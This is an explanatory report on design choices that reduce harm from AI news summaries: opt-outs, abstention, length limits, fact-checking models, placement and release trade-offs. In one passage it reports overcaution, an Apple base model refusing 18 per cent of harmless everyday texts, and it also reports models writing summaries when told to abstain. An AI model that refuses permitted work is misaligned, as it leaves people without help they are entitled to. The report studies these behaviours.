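An opt-out can protect a publisher's name better than a label can, because an AI feature that doesn't use a publisher's articles is less likely to show its name. A prominent link to the publisher helps readers find the original and discover a mistake, but it also makes the publisher look responsible for a false summary. To avoid this, Google would have to credit the publisher for the reporting and itself for the wording.

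## Which length limits and design choices reduce the harm?

A label does not change a summary's wording. Apple and Google can prevent more harm through the decisions they make before a summary appears, starting with whether to summarise a message at all. Hardly anyone has tested these decisions on notifications or headlines, so much of the evidence comes from related fields such as emergency alerts and online shopping.

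### Whether to summarise

The surest way to prevent false news summaries is to stop summarising news. Apple did this in iOS 18.3 by switching off summaries for whole categories of app. Exclusion prevents every kind of error, including misleading omissions, and the software doesn't have to tell good summaries from bad ones. But it also removes the good summaries, and Apple applied it by type of app rather than type of message. 9to5Mac's *This small iOS 18.3 feature removal is a mystery to me* lists Disney+, Shazam and YouTube among the apps that lost their summaries, and the entertainment category also includes colouring books. The writer's best guess at the reason was that podcast titles can resemble headlines. Apple still summarised fraud warnings from banks, although an error in one of those could do more harm than an error about a darts final.

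Making summaries opt-in keeps them available to people who want them and reduces the number of people who see errors, but those who opt in see just as many errors as before. The opt-in also has to be a real choice, and reports differ on whether iOS 26 offers one. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reported that news summaries would turn on automatically with Apple Intelligence. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* and AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* describe a set-up screen where owners decide. These two reports are more convincing because their descriptions of the screen match, while iDownloadBlog's makes only a general statement.

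Pass-through prevents invented statements by showing the publisher's own words. It would have little downside in Google Discover, because every article already has a headline. On a phone, it usually gives the owner more to read, but Apple's summary of three BBC alerts had 19 words, as many as the BBC's own alert about Luigi Mangione. The phone could have shown that alert in full in about the same space, and shown the other two stories after a tap.

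Publishers write misleading headlines too, and a phone may cut off the part that matters. The original headline of the AMD story ended "On Popular German Retailer", so cutting off the end would have removed the same qualifier that Google's model removed. But readers can see that a headline is incomplete if the screen marks the cut.

A compromise between copying and rewriting is to let the model write but push it towards the source's wording. *BLooP* (2026) does this without extra training, by favouring pairs of neighbouring words that occur in the source. The BBC's alert contained "angry outburst" but not "shoots himself", so the method would have made the true line more likely and the false one less likely. People who compared summaries written with and without the method found those written with it more faithful and not significantly less informative or readable. The method can't do much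 about omissions, since a title made entirely of the source's words can still leave out the shop.

With abstention, the system decides for each story whether to write a summary. This would keep most sound summaries if models could recognise when they had nothing sound to write, but they have been poor at this. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models what a set of documents said about a topic, and told them to answer "No insights found" if the documents didn't cover it. In 250 test cases, none of the documents covered the topic. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, abstained in 71 per cent of the news cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79 per cent. All the models abstained less often as the number of documents grew. These models are more than two years old, and current ones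 may do much better.

A model can also abstain too often, as Apple's base model did when it refused 18 per cent of harmless everyday texts. A simple rule could make part of the decision without a model, by showing the original whenever it fits the screen or contains a word such as "not", "denies" or "if" that the summary lacks. Such a rule would withhold some good summaries, but it needs almost no computing power and a designer can predict what it will do.

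### What to feed the model

An iPhone's model works from the alert, which may be too short to show what an ambiguous phrase means. Giving it the article should reduce such errors. Chaganti (2026) provides some evidence for this in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*. He trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to summarise news on a laptop, and had three other models check the summaries against the articles. The summaries were faithful for 79 per cent of articles longer than 1,200 characters, but only 55 per cent of shorter items. One summary of a short item described somebody's presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", a comparison that was not in the source.

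This result doesn't apply directly to phone summaries. Only 22 of the 93 test items were short, and Chaganti treats the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. The small model had also learned to write about three sentences regardless of the source's length, so it had to pad its summaries of short items. A phone summary is shorter than its source and needs no padding.

A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, summarised 95 per cent of the short items faithfully. Chaganti calculated that sending only the short items to this model would raise the faithful share across all 93 articles from 73 to 83 per cent. It would also double the time needed for 500 articles, from about 7 minutes to 14, and make the writing somewhat plainer. A phone maker could do the same with alerts by using its best model for those with the shortest source text.

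Using the article also has drawbacks. The phone has to fetch it, which takes time and may fail if the article is behind a paywall. The model also has to find the main point, which an editor has already chosen in the alert. The obvious solution is to give the model both, so that it can use the alert to decide what the summary is about and the article to clarify doubtful wording. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

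Google's Discover titles have the opposite problem because they draw on many articles at once. If the model had worked only from PCMag's article, its source would have denied the claim "US reverses foreign drone ban". The model could still have left out the denial, but a checker could have compared the title with one clear text.

Summarising one story at a time prevents the AI from merging unrelated alerts into a single false statement, but it doesn't make each claim more reliable. Three separate lines contain as many claims as one combined line, but an error in one can't affect the others. Separate lines also take up more space on the lock screen.

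Belem and colleagues found that most models' error rates changed by no more than about five percentage points as the number of documents rose from two to ten, although the summaries covered less of the relevant information. They never tested a single document, so this doesn't show how many errors come from combining several documents in one summary. Apple's instructions told the model to focus on the topic that all the notifications share. When Belem and colleagues tried something similar, asking for only the information that several documents had in common, the summaries became shorter, but the share of wrong statements in the news summaries rose by about 10 percentage points. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, which counted a true statement as wrong if only one document contained it.

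*Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (Lane, 2026) reports that apps can't opt out of Apple's rewriting, but can influence how the phone groups their alerts by labeling the ones that belong together. A news app could give each story its own label, so that only updates to the same story are stacked together. Lane also advises limiting each alert to one idea and making it understandable on its own. She wrote this for the notification company Courier and gives no test results.

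### How many words to allow

The best evidence on the length of phone messages comes from Wireless Emergency Alerts, which US authorities send to every phone in a threatened area. The limit was 90 characters until 2019, when authorities gained the option of 360. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) checked 6,080 alerts from 2012 to 2022 for five things people need to know. Olson gives the percentages for each limit in a presentation of the same title for the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

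| The alert included | 90 characters | 360 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 81.2 | 91.5 |
| Name of the hazard | 70.3 | 80.6 |
| What to do | 64.0 | 88.0 |
| Time | 32.8 | 53.5 |
| Who sent it | 26.6 | 52.1 |
| All five | 2.9 | 21.1 |

Under the tighter limit, officials usually kept the place and the danger and left out the time and the sender. News titles tend to omit similar details, such as the period a figure covers or who made a claim. Complete alerts were seven times as common when officials had four times the space, but almost four in five of the longer alerts were still incomplete, so a higher limit doesn't ensure that writers include the missing details. The longer alerts are also more recent, so better training may account for part of the improvement.

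Experiments suggest that the added detail helps readers. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) compared alerts of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters and found that the longest worked best. The short ones did much less to change what people already believed about a hazard, even when those beliefs didn't fit the emergency they faced. We would expect this if readers fill the gaps in a short message with their own assumptions.

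Later experiments tried a length that fits on one phone screen. START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports in *Study shows longer emergency text alerts improve safety* that people said they understood and believed 280-character alerts better than 90- or 140-character ones. Some members of its focus groups called 1,380 characters too long.

"Luigi Mangione shoots himself" has 29 characters, about a third of the length that did worst in these experiments. But a news title can be shorter than a flood warning because it doesn't have to include instructions, so Google can't use these results to set a word limit. No comparable experiment on news titles seems to exist. The headline experiments described earlier varied the content of headlines and changed their length only incidentally.

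A flexible limit would allow extra words only where a story needs them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five words are enough for four stories in five, and the rest need nine. A fixed limit of five words would be too short for a fifth of the stories, while a fixed limit of nine would suit them all but could lead the model to pad the summaries that need only five. With a flexible limit, summaries would average 5.8 words. The instruction should specify that the extra words are for a denial, a condition, or the source or scope of a claim. The layout has to accommodate lines of different lengths, which is harder on a lock screen than in a scrolling feed.

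GPT-5 repaired most misleading headlines with at most three more words, which supports a flexible limit, though those headlines were much longer to begin with. But a model has to recognise which stories need the extra words, and the smaller models in that study were poor at this. A flexible limit will therefore probably work best with a check that identifies what is missing.

Word order matters too. START found that people understood a 280-character alert better when it named the sender first instead of last. "German shop: AMD outsells Nvidia" likewise begins with the detail that limits the claim, so that detail stays visible if the screen cuts off the end of the line.

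Designers can also keep the summary short and put the full text one tap away, as Apple does. This takes no extra space and lets anyone who doubts a summary check it quickly. In a survey after a flood in Boulder, Colorado, Bean and colleagues found that people who had received an alert with a link began checking the news sooner than people whose alerts had none. This may not hold for everyday notifications, because people who may be in danger have a stronger reason to look for more information than someone glancing at sports results. Readers who see no reason to doubt a summary are also unlikely to open the full text to check it.

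### Checking the summary before display

A system can compare each summary with its source and withhold the ones that fail. A single quality score is not much use for this, because a summary can fail in different ways that need different remedies. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, give each summary three scores. A language model first looks for factual errors in every sentence. It then takes a list of key facts, which a person or a model has drawn up, and finds the sentences of the summary that contain each one. The scores are simple fractions:

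- Faithfulness = sentences without a factual error ÷ all sentences
- Completeness = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts
- Conciseness = sentences that contain a key fact ÷ all sentences

In the paper's example, a summary has three sentences and the source has four key facts. Only one sentence is free of errors, so faithfulness is 33 per cent. Three key facts appear, so completeness is 75 per cent. Two sentences contain a key fact, so conciseness is about 67 per cent. Averaging the three scores to get 58 per cent would hide the errors in two of the three sentences. A product should withhold a summary with low faithfulness, but it might fix low completeness with a few more words.

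These scores become crude when the summary is a single line, because faithfulness and conciseness can then only be 0 or 100 per cent. "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" scores 100 per cent on both if the checker accepts it as literally true. Its completeness score is low, but so is that of "Hyundai, Kia gain share", which is harmless. A completeness threshold strict enough to reject the AMD title would therefore reject nearly every four-word title.

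The checker would have to identify which missing facts change the meaning. It could require certain key facts, such as a denial or the fact that a figure comes from a single shop. It could also compare what a reader would conclude from the headline with what the article supports. OMGuard does this, but Li and colleagues tested it on longer headlines with pictures.

Large models were already good at detecting plain factual errors in 2024. Song and colleagues compared models' verdicts on single sentences with those of human annotators. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty sentences flagged and the share of sound sentences passed, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 92.0 per cent and GPT-4o 91.8. Phi-2, a 2023 model with 2.7 billion parameters, close in size to Apple's, scored 48.1. Small models have improved since, but a phone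 maker can't assume that the model writing its summaries can also check them. Running a larger checker on a server would take longer and would send the owner's notifications off the phone. Google, however, can check a Discover title once, on its own servers, before showing it to everyone.

Removing bad statements after the model has written a summary helps only a little. Belem and colleagues tried five simple ways of doing this, which lowered the share of hallucinated content by at most 7 percentage points and lost up to 6 per cent of the relevant information.

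A checker also needs to see the whole source. When Chaganti showed his judges only the first 1,200 characters of each article, they marked many accurate statements as unsupported because the support came later. A product that relied on such a checker would withhold good summaries.

When a checker sees only a headline, the wording can influence its verdict. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested this on four Chinese models. They wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events, including a neutral one, an emotional one with an approximate number, and a positive one. The models rated how misleading each headline was and how serious the event was, both from 1 to 5.

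Emotional headlines raised the ratings of seriousness by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive ones lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52, even though the events were the same under every headline. When the models could also read the article, this bias shrank by between 54 per cent (for MiMo) and 80 per cent (for Dots), but it didn't disappear in any of them.

A phone that uses a model to decide which alerts are urgent could promote the most dramatic wording, and one that checks a summary only against the alert could repeat the alert's slant. Giving the model the article is an effective but partial remedy. The exact figures are less certain, because the headlines often differed in more than one respect and Zhou and Zhang did not calculate how much the results would vary with a different choice of events. However, across 29 pairs of real headlines, every model on average rated the manipulative version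 as more misleading than the neutral one.

### Where to show it

A summary that passes the check can still influence readers more or less, depending on what they see before it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with AI summaries of Amazon reviews. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. After every step, they rated the product from 1 to 5 and said how likely they were to buy it. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so the summary and the reviews agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

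In the study's statistical model, a summary shown before the reviews moved people's opinion of the product by about 0.89 points in the summary's direction, compared with 0.39 points for a summary shown after them. Reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, people tended to side with the reviews. So readers who saw a misleading summary first could still correct their opinion if they went on to read the reviews.

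Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first. This may be partly because the sales description had already given people a good opinion of the product, so their opinion had more room to fall than to rise.

Participants also underestimated how much the summary influenced them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16 per cent of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent. Asking users whether they rely on summaries is therefore a poor way to find out. Extra warnings may not help much, since the summary influenced these participants even though they were already sceptical of AI.

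The result supports showing the publisher's headline first and the AI summary below it. Google could easily do this in Discover. Apple's lock screen does the opposite: the summary replaces the alerts, and many readers will never see anything else. Wang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research showing that people are less likely to click on Google's search results when an AI summary appears. Putting the original first takes up space and makes the summary less convenient, which may be why companies don't do it. The experiment used paragraph-long summaries of opinions, so the effect could be quite different in size for a news title of a few words.

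### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release news summaries with a checker. The numbers here are invented. The model writes a million summaries a day, and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are misleading. The checker catches 90 per cent of the misleading summaries (its hit rate) and wrongly rejects 6 per cent of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). Its balanced accuracy is 92 per cent, about the same as that of the best checkers in Song and colleagues' test.

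- Misleading summaries that still get through: 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000
- Sound summaries withheld: 990,000 × 0.06 = 59,400

The phone then shows 931,600 summaries, of which about 0.11 per cent are misleading, down from 1 per cent. But the checker also withholds between six and seven sound summaries for every misleading one it catches. This happens even with a good checker, because sound summaries are so much more common.

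The company can make the checker stricter or more lenient. The next table assumes, for simplicity, that the checker's balanced accuracy stays at 92 per cent either way.

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misleading shown | Sound withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 85% | 1% | 1,500 | 9,900 |
| Middle | 90% | 6% | 1,000 | 59,400 |
| Strict | 98% | 14% | 200 | 138,600 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops another 500 misleading summaries and withholds another 49,500 sound ones, or 99 sound summaries for each misleading one. The ratio is the same when moving from middle to strict. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the reader sees instead. If the phone falls back on the publisher's alert, withholding a sound summary means someone spends a few more seconds reading, and the strict setting looks reasonable for news. If the phone showed nothing,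 138,600 people a day could miss an alert.

The result also depends on which errors the checker can detect. Suppose that half of the 10,000 misleading summaries contain a false statement and half are literally true but leave out something important. If the checker catches 90 per cent of the false summaries but only 20 per cent of those with omissions, it misses 500 of the first kind and 4,000 of the second, or 4,500 in all. A company that had tested its checker only on false statements would expect it to miss 1,000.
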